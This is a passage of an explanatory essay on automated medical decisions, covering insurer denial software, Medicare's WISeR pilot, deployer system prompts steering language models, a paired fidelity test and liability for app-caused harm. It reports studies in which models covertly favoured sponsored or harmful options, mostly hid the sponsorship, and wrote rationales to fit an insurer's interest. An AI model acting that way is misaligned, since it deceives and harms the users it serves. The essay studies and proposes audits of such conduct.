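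The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary nursing-facility care. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. The summary does not connect these denials to nH Predict. They also concerned admission, whereas Lokken's family disputed when his coverage should end.

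### What makes a review real

The PxDx batches, as former Cigna doctors described them, are a very clear example of doctors signing off in name only. The signatures also served a legal purpose, since state rules required a doctor's review and the signatures made it look as if one had taken place.

Cigna's other reviews were slower than those done through PxDx but still hurried. In early 2022, its dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a decision about hospital discharge, according to a ProPublica article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group. Debby Day, who reviewed claims at Cigna for 15 years, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the work well in four minutes.

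The reviewer also needs information that the software did not have or could not weigh. For the woman with the broken hip, that means her clinical notes and her own doctor's reasons for keeping her. A reviewer who sees only the forecast can check little more than the arithmetic. The reviewer must also have the authority to approve the extra days. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth's employees lacked that authority.

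A reviewer's authority means little if using it damages their career. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Day retired in 2022 after Cigna put her on a performance improvement programme, and she says her job was at risk because she had resisted the pressure for speed. Newser reported that Cigna calls her a "disgruntled" former employee and denies that its policies encourage denials. Whoever is right about Day, a doctor who scores better by agreeing with the software has a reason not to look for its mistakes.

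Clinicians defer to bad advice even under good conditions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without software, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding an explanation of what the model had based its advice on barely helped, leaving accuracy 9.1 points lower than with no advice. These clinicians had the patient's details and no employer who preferred one answer. An insurer's reviewer may have less information and be under more pressure, though nobody has run the same experiment on insurance decisions.

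The rate at which reviewers disagree with the software helps show whether they are really reviewing its decisions. The dermatologists who checked DERM's discharges in Salford often overruled it, so they were plainly reviewing them. If an insurer's doctors almost never overrule a denial, the software may be excellent, but the insurer should have to prove that with an independent sample. In the later stages of Utah's prescribing trials, a doctor named on a prescription may never have the chance to disagree.

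### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical question, can make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, and the software may not rely solely on data about groups. The law lets insurers automate approvals, which is sensible because a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money, whereas patients can go without treatment if a denial is wrong.

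A PxDx batch would fail this test, since the doctor considered nothing about the patient. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not limit productivity targets, so an insurer could show the reviewer the record and still give her only thirty seconds. The law also does not apply to employers that fund their own health plans, which are governed by federal law.

Medicare Advantage has similar rules. Under federal regulations, an insurer deciding whether care is necessary must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they could use software to help predict the length of a stay but could not end a patient's care based on the prediction alone. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of doing almost exactly that. But because these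 federal rules exist, Judge Tunheim dismissed the claims that would have tested whether the denials were reasonable. CMS is mainly responsible for enforcing the rules.

### Paying vendors for denials

CMS has since brought similar review to traditional Medicare, which had rarely used prior authorization. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model began in January 2026 and will run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help check requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. If a provider does not request authorization in advance, its claim is reviewed after treatment and before payment (CMS, 2025).

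Medicare's WISeR program is testing AI review of care in response to a real spending problem. Average Medicare spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. WISeR excludes emergencies and does not change what Medicare covers. CMS also requires a licensed clinician, not AI, to recommend any refusal.

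But the companies earn money when Medicare doesn't pay. CMS calculates the spending a refusal avoided, applies a discount and a payment rate, and adjusts the result for the company's accuracy and timeliness. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports an allegation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, that a company's share can reach 20% of the savings. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reported that CMS says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. In the records EFF obtained, however, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

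Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 injections worth $500 each and keeps 20%, or $100,000. If it wrongly refuses another 200 and suffers the full 10% reduction, it earns $108,000. At that penalty, a company gains whenever poor quality leads to at least an eighth more lasting refusals. The company gets nothing if the provider resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, according to The National Law Review, so it profits from wrong refusals when the patient or the clinic gives up. A flat fee per request, which Skin Analytics charges for DERM, would remove this incentive.

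In the first three months, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. Some of these refusals may have happened because clinics had not yet learned to complete the paperwork. CMS made Virtix submit a corrective action plan for missing deadlines, not for the accuracy of its AI, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The delays have affected patients such as Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one of his regular spinal injections, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026).

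The best evidence so far compares the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June 2026, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and visits for the other listed services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need prior authorization, so the programme probably caused the fall. Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped requesting authorization, and their patients would not appear in any count of refusals. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". CMS could begin to find out by having independent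 doctors review a random sample of the refusals, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

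## Language models told to serve the clinic, the insurer or the patient

General language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can answer medical questions for patients, clinics and insurers, and each business that uses one gives it written instructions. A company that wants medical software to favour its interests may now need only a paragraph of ordinary English, whereas NaviHealth needed the records of about six million patients to build nH Predict. If the model's answer triggers a prescription, a booking or a refusal that no clinician reviews, whoever wrote the instructions helped to shape that decision. Researchers have started to measure how much such instructions change a model's advice, though mostly outside medicine.

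### Instructions the patient never sees

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, given all the text before it. When a patient types a question into a clinic's app, the model usually receives a system prompt, which the deployer has written and the app adds to every conversation, followed by the patient's message. The model processes the two together, so a sentence about either the clinic or the patient can change the answer.

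*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how models respond to patients' stated preferences, prints the system prompt it used. The prompt describes the model as a decision-support assistant for a physician and instructs it to give evidence-based recommendations that take the patient's values into account. A deployer could add a line: "Where two treatments are both reasonable, prefer the one this clinic provides." Suppose a man with an arthritic knee asks an app with this prompt what to do. Physiotherapy exercises and a steroid injection might both be reasonable, but the clinic offers only injections. The model could recommend the injection and give him accurate medical reasons for it.

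The man sees his question and the answer but not the system prompt, which stays on the company's servers. If he asked the app for its instructions, he couldn't check that the reply was complete. The clinic can also rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model, so his neighbour may have had different advice last week for no medical reason. The booking programs had a numerical objective that outsiders could study, but a system prompt can express a preference without using numbers.

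### One boy and two roles

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2024) gave an early demonstration that GPT-4's advice about a patient could change depending on whom it was told to serve. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes the patient as a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when prompted to answer as a paediatric endocrinologist, but produced a scientific rationale for refusing the treatment when prompted to answer for a health insurer.

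The demonstration used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and newer models have since replaced. It was also a single case in which the prompt assigned the model a side, and an employee told to draft the insurer's letter would probably have written something similar. Still, it showed that a fluent, well-informed rationale is poor evidence that the medical facts led to the conclusion, because the model wrote a rationale for either conclusion from the same facts.

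In 2024 Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the article, ran a larger experiment with 200 pairs of simulated patients. He decided which patient in each pair should come first and compared his choices with those of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. The models agreed with him less when the cases were ambiguous, and GPT-4 sometimes contradicted its own earlier answers. Showing the models some sample decisions brought GPT-4 closer to Kohane's choices but moved Claude further from them. One doctor's opinion is a weak standard, but a deployer should probably still take the last result as a warning that instructions that improve one model can make another worse.

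### What models do with a sponsor

The most direct evidence about a deployer's financial interest comes from travel booking. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants that recommend flights. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, favouring airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

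Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. If the same thing happened in medicine, a patient's apparent wealth could affect which treatment the models recommended.

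GPT-5.1 also failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus failed to 98% of the time. A model that more often favors the customer's interests therefore isn't necessarily more likely to disclose the conflict. In another test, the sponsor offered a service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan, and GPT-5.1 still recommended it 71% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on 12 models and found that sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the user asked for a neutral comparison table. This defence did not apply to the harmful service. The man with the bad knee could ask for a table of treatments with their benefits, risks and prices, but he would first have to suspect a bias. He would have no chance to ask if an insurer's software refused his claim without a conversation.

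It is unclear how much of this applies to medicine. The benefits of treatments are harder to compare than fares, which could weaken a bias or make it less visible. Developers may also have trained their models to be more careful about health, although the loan result is a reason not to assume so. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health, and neither showed systematic commercial steering. With only two studies, this is limited evidence in the models' favour. Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, warn that advertising through such models may affect patients' choices of clinicians, tests and treatments.

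### Medical advice that depends on who is asking

Medical researchers have paid more attention to how a model's advice changes with who is asking than to how it changes with who is paying. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may bleed. One version described the patient in the third person, and three used the patient's own voice. Across all versions, the models agreed with a team of specialists in 71.6% to 80.0% of cases.

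ChatGPT recommended intervention more often than the specialists in every version. Gemini did so in the third-person version (p = 0.001) but showed no significant tendency in the patient's voice, and Claude showed none in any version. Gemini's results suggest that wording alone can shift a recommendation about brain surgery, but they don't prove it, because a result can be significant in one version and not in another even when the model's answers hardly differ. Directly comparing Gemini's answers to the same patient under both wordings would give stronger evidence.

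*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases, varying who asked the question. Across 35,055 answers, the models advised consulting a professional 95% of the time when a patient or caregiver asked and 66% when a clinician did. Only 11% of all answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. It makes sense to advise clinicians to consult a professional less often, since they are professionals themselves, but this advice is the nearest thing an ordinary chatbot has to escalation. A deployer that found it bad for business might be able to suppress much of it by writing in the system prompt that the user is a clinician.

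### A paired test of fidelity

Neither medical experiment varied what the deployer stood to gain, but a buyer or regulator could do so fairly easily. The tester would run a set of realistic patient histories through two versions of the system prompt that differ only in the deployer's interest. For example, the clinic could earn $400 from every knee injection in one version and the same amount whatever the patient chooses in the other. The tester would then compare how often the software recommends each treatment. Because the patient histories are identical, any difference too large to be chance must come from the deployer's interest.

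Many of the patient histories in the test should describe cases where independent clinicians consider both treatments reasonable, because a preference is easiest to hide in those cases. The test could show, for instance, whether Nolla's acne app favours the company's own creams over cheap generic ones.

The results below are invented, for 400 histories:

| | Injection recommended when the clinic gains nothing | Injection not recommended when the clinic gains nothing | Total |
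|---|---|---|---|
| Injection recommended when the clinic gains $400 | 92 | 38 | 130 |
| Injection not recommended when the clinic gains $400 | 14 | 256 | 270 |
| Total | 106 | 294 | 400 |

The clinic's interest raises the recommendation rate from 26.5% to 32.5%, a difference of 6 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 52 histories where the answer changed. The model added the injection in 38 of them (b) and dropped it in 14 (c). If the interest had no effect, these two counts should be about equal. With n histories, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 1.8 points here. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 to 9.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For 10,000 patients like these, the best estimate is 600 extra injections.

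Testing both versions on the same patient histories makes the test much more sensitive. If the tester had used 400 different patients for each version and found the same two rates, the confidence interval for the difference would have run from just below zero to about 12 percentage points, and the clinic could have attributed the difference to chance.

Models can also answer the same question differently on different days, so the tester should run the neutral version twice. If those two runs disagreed on 28 histories, 14 in each direction, ordinary variation would account for the 14 injections that disappeared in the main comparison but not for all 38 that appeared.

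Software should not pass just because the tester found no significant difference, since a small enough test will rarely find one. The regulator should decide beforehand how large a difference it will tolerate, say 2 points, and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. Even perfectly loyal software whose answers changed at random in 28 of 400 histories would have an interval of 2.6 points either side of zero, so it would need about 700 histories to pass. Small differences are worth detecting. Kohane has said that a 3% fall in authorisation rates across a whole system could redirect billions of dollars. If answers changed as often as in the invented table, a test would need about 1,100 histories for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3 points, and about 10,000 for a shift of 1 point. Software can be tested cheaply on that many histories, but a doctor could not get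 through them and would remember her first answers anyway.

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how models choose between physicians, is a good template for other audits. It gave every model the same 3,024 choices and repeated some of them five times. Its analysis plan, including the limits for treating two results as equivalent, was final before anyone analysed the main data. A company that tests its own software should also have to settle its plan first, because otherwise it could keep changing the test until it passed.

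The tester also has to see the real system prompt, and even that may not be enough, because a clinic could express its financial interest in purely clinical language, as Practice Fusion did for Purdue in its alert. Suppose the clinic wrote "Offer injections early to patients with persistent pain." Removing every reference to money would leave that instruction in both versions of the prompt, and the software would pass. Somebody independent therefore also has to compare the instructions with medical guidelines. The test also doesn't measure the quality of care, so a program that recommended injections to everyone, whatever the clinic earned, would get a perfect score.

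### Building loyalty in

Some researchers want to design loyalty into the software, not only test for it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes treating conversational agents as digital fiduciaries if their design encourages people to rely on them as advisers. Erickson accepts that ordinary tools have no duties, but argues that the companies that design and deploy the agents can bear them. A clinic would have to disclose its conflicts of interest, perhaps at the top of a message, or remove them. If a conflict could seriously harm the patient, the agent might have to decline to advise. The clinic also could not sell or exploit what patients told the agent, or keep them chatting at the expense of their health.

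Disclosure is the easiest of these requirements to meet and probably the least useful to patients. A patient who reads that the clinic earns money from injections still doesn't know whether he needs one. Disclosure alone also wouldn't excuse a doctor under the AMA's rule on conflicts of interest. The models in the flight experiment often left out the sponsorship, so a clinic that has to disclose something should put a fixed notice in the app rather than rely on the model to mention it.

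*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding an "ethical reasoning module", software that reviews the medical agent's decisions, discusses them with the agent and records the inputs, outputs and reasoning. The deployer would need regulatory approval for the module and a trained ethics committee to examine the agent's decisions. The deployer would also have to define in advance which decisions, such as those about irreversible treatments, require a person to step in, and record who that person was.

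The record may not show whether an incentive affected the advice. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a business experiment in which a model had to advise on whether to end a research programme. In one trial, the model calculated in its written reasoning that ending the programme would save $75,000 and lift profits above the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. It then wrote that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. An auditor who read this could not tell whether the bonus had affected the advice, and would learn more by running the case again without the bonus. If the clinic writes the instructions for both the agent and the module, the module could also share the preference it is supposed to detect.

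Bisson and colleagues' other main proposal is a structured profile of each patient's preferences, drawn from advance directives and surveys of the patient's values. The deployer would have to collect this information, update it as patients change their minds, and use it in decisions. Without such a profile, decisions reflect whatever priorities the model has. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured those priorities with 50 clinical dilemmas and warns that relying on a single model could impose one set on everyone. A patient who dislikes a doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but this won't help much if every clinic nearby uses the same model.

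The paired test can check whether a profile affects the recommendations. The tester keeps the clinic's interest fixed and changes the patient's wishes, and this time the recommendations should change. If the software recommends the injection just as often to people who say they are terrified of needles, the profile has no effect. The prompt in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* had the model report separately whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and whether they had influenced its recommendation. The distinction is right, but the model's own report is weaker evidence than a change in its recommendations.

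Being loyal to a patient also differs from obeying them. Bisson and colleagues imagine a 67-year-old patient with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment after two treatments have failed. In one version, the software overrides this wish and recommends palliative care. In the other, it gives the treatment, and the patient dies after severe side effects. A profile would record the wish accurately in both versions without settling what to do. A good doctor would ask what the patient hoped to gain and whether they understood the odds, so software should hand this decision to a clinician.

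### Cost and other patients

A common objection to software that is loyal to the patient is that someone has to consider cost. If a health service's software ordered every scan with the slightest chance of helping, the service would run out of money for other patients. Bisson and colleagues include justice among the principles that medical agents must respect, and note that clinicians in the COVID-19 pandemic sometimes took a ventilator from one patient to give another a better chance. They also worry that software making such choices could shift gradually from caring for patients to containing costs.

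Fidelity has never required doctors to ignore cost, so the objection is sound, but it justifies only some instructions. A health service can fairly adopt a public rule that everyone with an arthritic knee tries six weeks of exercises before an injection, even though a particular patient might prefer the injection now. A clinic can't appeal to fairness if it keeps the money it saves and secretly tells its software to talk patients out of injections. A deployer that claims to be rationing should therefore be willing to show the instruction to the patients it affects. The paired test can also allow for honest rationing if the tester includes the public rule in both versions and changes only who keeps the savings.

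When two patients need the last hospital bed, as in some of the harder choices Kohane had in mind, no recommendation can put both first. It seems better to have a different program make an honest case for each patient, and a separate body that gains nothing from a refusal decide between them. This would rule out an insurer that profits from refusals. Doctors already argue for their own patients before committees in a similar way.

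Software that puts one patient's interests first might also harm others. If every patient's app exaggerated symptoms to get an earlier appointment, the sickest people would lose their places to those whose apps exaggerated the most. But there have always been limits on what fiduciaries may do for the people they serve. A lawyer may not lie to a court for a client, and Erickson would let an agent refuse illegal or highly unethical requests and consider whether the harm would fall on other people. The deployer has to write these limits down in advance, and it should publish them, because "protecting other patients" could easily become an excuse for refusing expensive care.

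### An owner who can rewrite the instructions

A harder objection to answer is that a model can't be loyal if its owner can rewrite it. Even if the system prompt is good today, a new manager could add a sentence to it tomorrow. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a 3,600-trial study of profit mandates in fictional companies, notes that profit-oriented system prompts are already a widely available way to make models more permissive. Developers can also alter the model itself. *DeepSeek for healthcare*, a paper on models aligned with a state's interests, warns that deliberate manipulation of this kind may be extremely hard to identify and correct.

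A doctor's employer may also press her to recommend more injections, and may dismiss her if she doesn't. But she can refuse, tell the patient why, report the clinic and practise elsewhere. Models don't always comply either. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the cheaper flight in most trials despite the hint in its prompt. But this depends on how the developer trained the model, and the next version might behave differently. A clinic that disliked this behaviour could reword the prompt or switch models, which is much easier and quieter than replacing its doctors.

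Doctors should not be overrated in this comparison. Cigna's medical directors signed denials unread, though they could in principle have refused, and a system prompt controlled by an outside party might protect patients better than an employee who fears for her job.

The objection therefore refutes the idea that the model itself is loyal, but it doesn't rule out every arrangement that restricts the model's owner. IDx had an outside firm lock its eye-test software before the trial, and a regulator could ask for something similar here. An outside body would hold a copy of the system prompt, log who changed it and when, and repeat the paired test before new wording reached patients. It would also have to repeat the test for each new version of the model, because the same prompt can produce different answers from a different model. If a manager then tried to make the app prefer the clinic's own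 treatments, the outside body could refuse the change.

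## Who answers when a patient is harmed and no clinician decided

Even an app with locked instructions and a good test record will eventually harm a patient, who then needs money, an explanation and some assurance that it won't happen to others. American and European law let her pursue several people and organisations, but each can blame another, and philosophers disagree about whether it is always fair to blame anyone.

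### One overdue blood test

Suppose the woman with the lisinopril renews it through her clinic's app. The developer's software included a rule that sends patients to a doctor if their last kidney and potassium test was more than twelve months ago. This rule took up the doctors' afternoons, so the clinic raised the limit to twenty-four months. Its medical director, whose name appears on every prescription from the app, approved the change. The woman's last test was nineteen months ago, so the software sends the pharmacy a prescription for ninety days of tablets. None of the app's questions covers painkillers bought without a prescription, so she doesn't mention the ibuprofen she takes.

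Her kidneys have been getting worse since that test, and both drugs make it harder for them to clear potassium. Seven weeks later she collapses at work. The hospital measures her potassium at 7.1 millimoles per litre. The healthy range ends at about 5, and a level of 7 can stop the heart. She recovers after four days in intensive care, but she has a large bill and has lost a month's pay.

In the United States she could consider these claims, although the details differ from state to state:

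| Respondent | Claim | What she has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor who first prescribed lisinopril | Malpractice | He owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and so caused her injury |
| The medical director | Malpractice | The same, although he did not know she existed |
| The clinic, as deployer | Corporate negligence | The clinic itself was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the software, and this caused her injury |
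| The developer | Product liability | The software is a product, its design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused her injury |
| The regulator that allowed the software | Negligence | It owed a duty to her personally, and no immunity protects it |

Utah's agreement with Doctronic left patients free to bring claims like these.

### The two doctors

Her own doctor's original prescription was sound. She could argue that he should have ordered a yearly blood test, and an expert witness would probably agree. He might reply that he used to notice overdue tests when he received renewal requests, and that the app had stopped those requests from reaching him. A jury could well accept this if the clinic never told him about the renewal.

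An expert can judge the medical director's decision more directly, by asking whether a competent doctor would let patients on lisinopril go two years without a blood test. But a malpractice claim normally requires a doctor-patient relationship, and he approved a rule, not her prescription. American courts have not settled whether approving a rule is enough. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a doctor can owe a duty without such a relationship if he could foresee that the patient would rely on his decision and come to harm, but other states are stricter.

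### The clinic and the developer

An employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence, which lawyers call vicarious liability. But *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains that in England and Wales the patient has to establish an employee's wrongdoing first. The American rule is similar. Nobody at the clinic made a mistake on the night of the renewal, so unless the medical director was negligent, the woman has to show that the clinic itself was.

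Courts in many states accept such claims against hospitals. Some states do not, and a small clinic or an online company could argue that the doctrine does not apply to it. If the claim goes ahead, she has good evidence, because the clinic's emails probably show why it raised the limit. Her case would be much harder if the clinic had kept the developer's limit and only failed to notice that a question about painkillers was missing.

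If she sues the developer, she may first have to argue that software is a product. American courts have often treated it as a service or as information, though some recent rulings have let claims about an app's design proceed. In many states she would also need to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which should be easy because adding one more question would have cost the developer almost nothing. The developer may also have owed her a warning. Makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet that duty by warning the doctor, but no doctor was involved here.

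The developer's best defence is that the clinic changed the limit. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a 2025 review, proposes that the developer be liable when a clinic uses an autonomous tool correctly, and that clinicians be liable when they use a tool that only assists them. This simple rule works well for the eye test, whose developer has accepted liability for its performance. But here the developer would argue that the clinic had used the tool incorrectly, and the clinic would reply that the developer had built a setting that went up to twenty-four months.

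Blaming each other may not help the companies much. If either the twelve-month limit or a question about painkillers would have stopped the renewal, then either company could have prevented the patient's injury by doing its part. Both failures therefore caused the injury, and a court can hold both companies liable and divide the damages between them.

A harmed patient is least likely to succeed in suing the regulator, because American governments usually keep their immunity from suits over decisions to grant or refuse permission. In England, Lawton and colleagues think a patient would struggle even to establish that the care regulator owed her a duty. A regulator mostly answers to politicians and the public, who can press it to change the rules or withdraw its permission.

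### Would the test have saved her?

Whoever she sues, the woman has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented her collapse. Suppose the experts agree on a 75% chance that a blood test at the time of the renewal would have revealed a problem, a 90% chance that a doctor would then have acted on the result, and a 70% chance that this would have kept her out of hospital. The chance of all three is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 47%, so she loses. If the experts had put the first figure at 85%, the result would be 54% and she would recover full damages.

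Some states soften this by letting patients recover damages for a lost chance, which here might mean 47% of her losses. In other states, the failure to test can protect the people responsible for it, because it also deprived her of the best evidence of what a test would have shown.

### The same injury in Europe

If the woman lived in Ireland, she would have an easier claim against the developer. The European Union's Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even when it runs on the developer's servers. She would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the developer refused. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, the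 court could presume the defect, the causal link or both once she had shown that they were likely.

The developer would also remain liable for faults introduced by its updates, or by the software's learning where the developer controls it. This addresses a problem Iong (2026) raises in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, that under older product law a developer could argue its software was sound when sold and became faulty later. The developer also could not reduce the patient's compensation because the clinic had been careless too.

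Her claim against the clinic would be no easier than before, because the European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault. She would therefore have the most legal help against the developer, although the clinic's decision to raise the limit may have been the worse failure. She could try to use that decision in her claim against the developer by arguing that a safe product would not have let a clinic set the limit at twenty-four months.

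In England and Wales, a harmed patient would still depend on a 1987 law based on the EU's previous directive. According to Lawton and colleagues, software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under that law.

The EU's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight. Developers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The clinic has to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act does not require a clinician to approve each renewal, so a nurse who reviewed the app's figures every week and could switch it off might be enough. These duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The delay could also affect compensation, because under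 the new directive a court can presume a defect if a product breaches mandatory safety rules, and the woman could not rely on the Act's oversight rules for this until then.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but a decision based on health data generally requires the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Even then, the clinic must safeguard the patient's interests, usually by letting them contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. A clinic probably could not avoid the article by having a clinician merely sign off on decisions, because European regulators do not count token human involvement. The right to contest a decision is most useful to patients who are denied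 treatment. The woman got the tablets she had asked for, so she had no reason to contest the decision until she collapsed.

### Compensation without an explanation

Suppose the clinic's insurer settles her claim for $150,000 on condition that she keeps the details private. She has her money, but the clinic has not explained the renewal to her and may leave the limit at twenty-four months.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an ethics paper on responsibility, argues that it matters who is liable even if the patient is compensated. A company may find it cheaper to pay claims than to fix a known problem. The paper also argues that professional regulation can remove bad clinicians, but that nothing comparable exists for software companies. This is a little too strong, since the FDA can seek the recall of a dangerous device. But a recall deals with the product and does not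 establish who decided to take the risk.

A licensing board can make a doctor explain a decision, retrain or stop practising. It could take any of these steps against the medical director, unless the state had promised not to, as Utah did for doctors who only lend their names to Doctronic's renewals. It cannot discipline software or a clinic manager without a licence, even if the manager proposed the higher limit and the medical director merely agreed.

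To answer properly for the injury, the clinic would have to tell the woman which rule allowed the renewal and who had changed it. It would also have to restore the limit and find every other patient whose drug the app had renewed on an old test. Suppose 6,000 such renewals each saved $30 of a doctor's time. The clinic gained $180,000, but most of those patients were not harmed, so they can recover nothing under malpractice law.

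*Codifying Physicians’ Fiduciary Duty to Rebuild Patient-Physician Trust in China* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) recommends disgorgement, a fiduciary remedy that makes a disloyal doctor give up the gain even if the patient suffered no physical injury. Under this remedy, the clinic would have to give up the $180,000. A court would first have to find that the clinic owed its patients a duty of loyalty, and that it raised the limit to save money rather than to get tablets to people sooner.

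### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be held responsible for certain harms, however well the law is drafted. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to act differently. An operator who follows an ordinary machine's manual is responsible if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because it changes its own rules and neither party can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

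One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could restore human control by checking every result, but Matthias points out that the software exists because there is no expert. Much the same is true of a renewal app that a clinic buys because its doctors have no time.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, apply the traditional conditions for moral accountability to AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system used 48 items from a patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. Patients can lose or retain fluid in ways the record does not capture, so the system might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. Doctors must either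 work out their own answer, so that the software adds little, or follow advice they can't fully understand. Habli and colleagues conclude that none of the people involved robustly meets the conditions. Rather than excuse everyone, they want to update the idea of accountability, include developers and safety engineers in it, and keep reassessing safety after a system goes into use.

Somebody entered the number twenty-four, so the woman's injury is not a case of this kind. Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct software that stores its knowledge as explicit rules. His gap would arise if, for example, the software had learned from two years of the clinic's records that doctors rarely acted on old blood tests, and had stopped escalating patients who had them. In that case, nobody chose the rule, and possibly nobody knew about it.

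Even when no clinician decided, somebody chose to let the software learn from live patients and drop a safety check without asking anyone. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that talk of a responsibility gap rests on false assumptions about technology and responsibility. She points to critics who deny that responsibility always requires control. Strict liability, under which people pay for harm without being at fault, is a counterexample, and engineers have professional duties for the risky things they build. On this view, a gap appears when people fail to assign duties, and they can close it by assigning them.

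*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a mirage. It argues that all the responsibility stays with people because software cannot be accountable: designers are responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting and its pressures, and operators for checking the output. This list is useful, but the woman's renewal had no operator to check it.

The critics seem right about law and institutions. A legislature can require clinics to pay for harm their software causes and to name someone to monitor it. Matthias has a better case about blame. If a careful developer, a careful clinic and a well-designed monitoring system all miss a strange interaction between two drugs, it may be wrong to blame any of them. But this happens in ordinary medicine too, and the clinic can still owe the patient money and an explanation.

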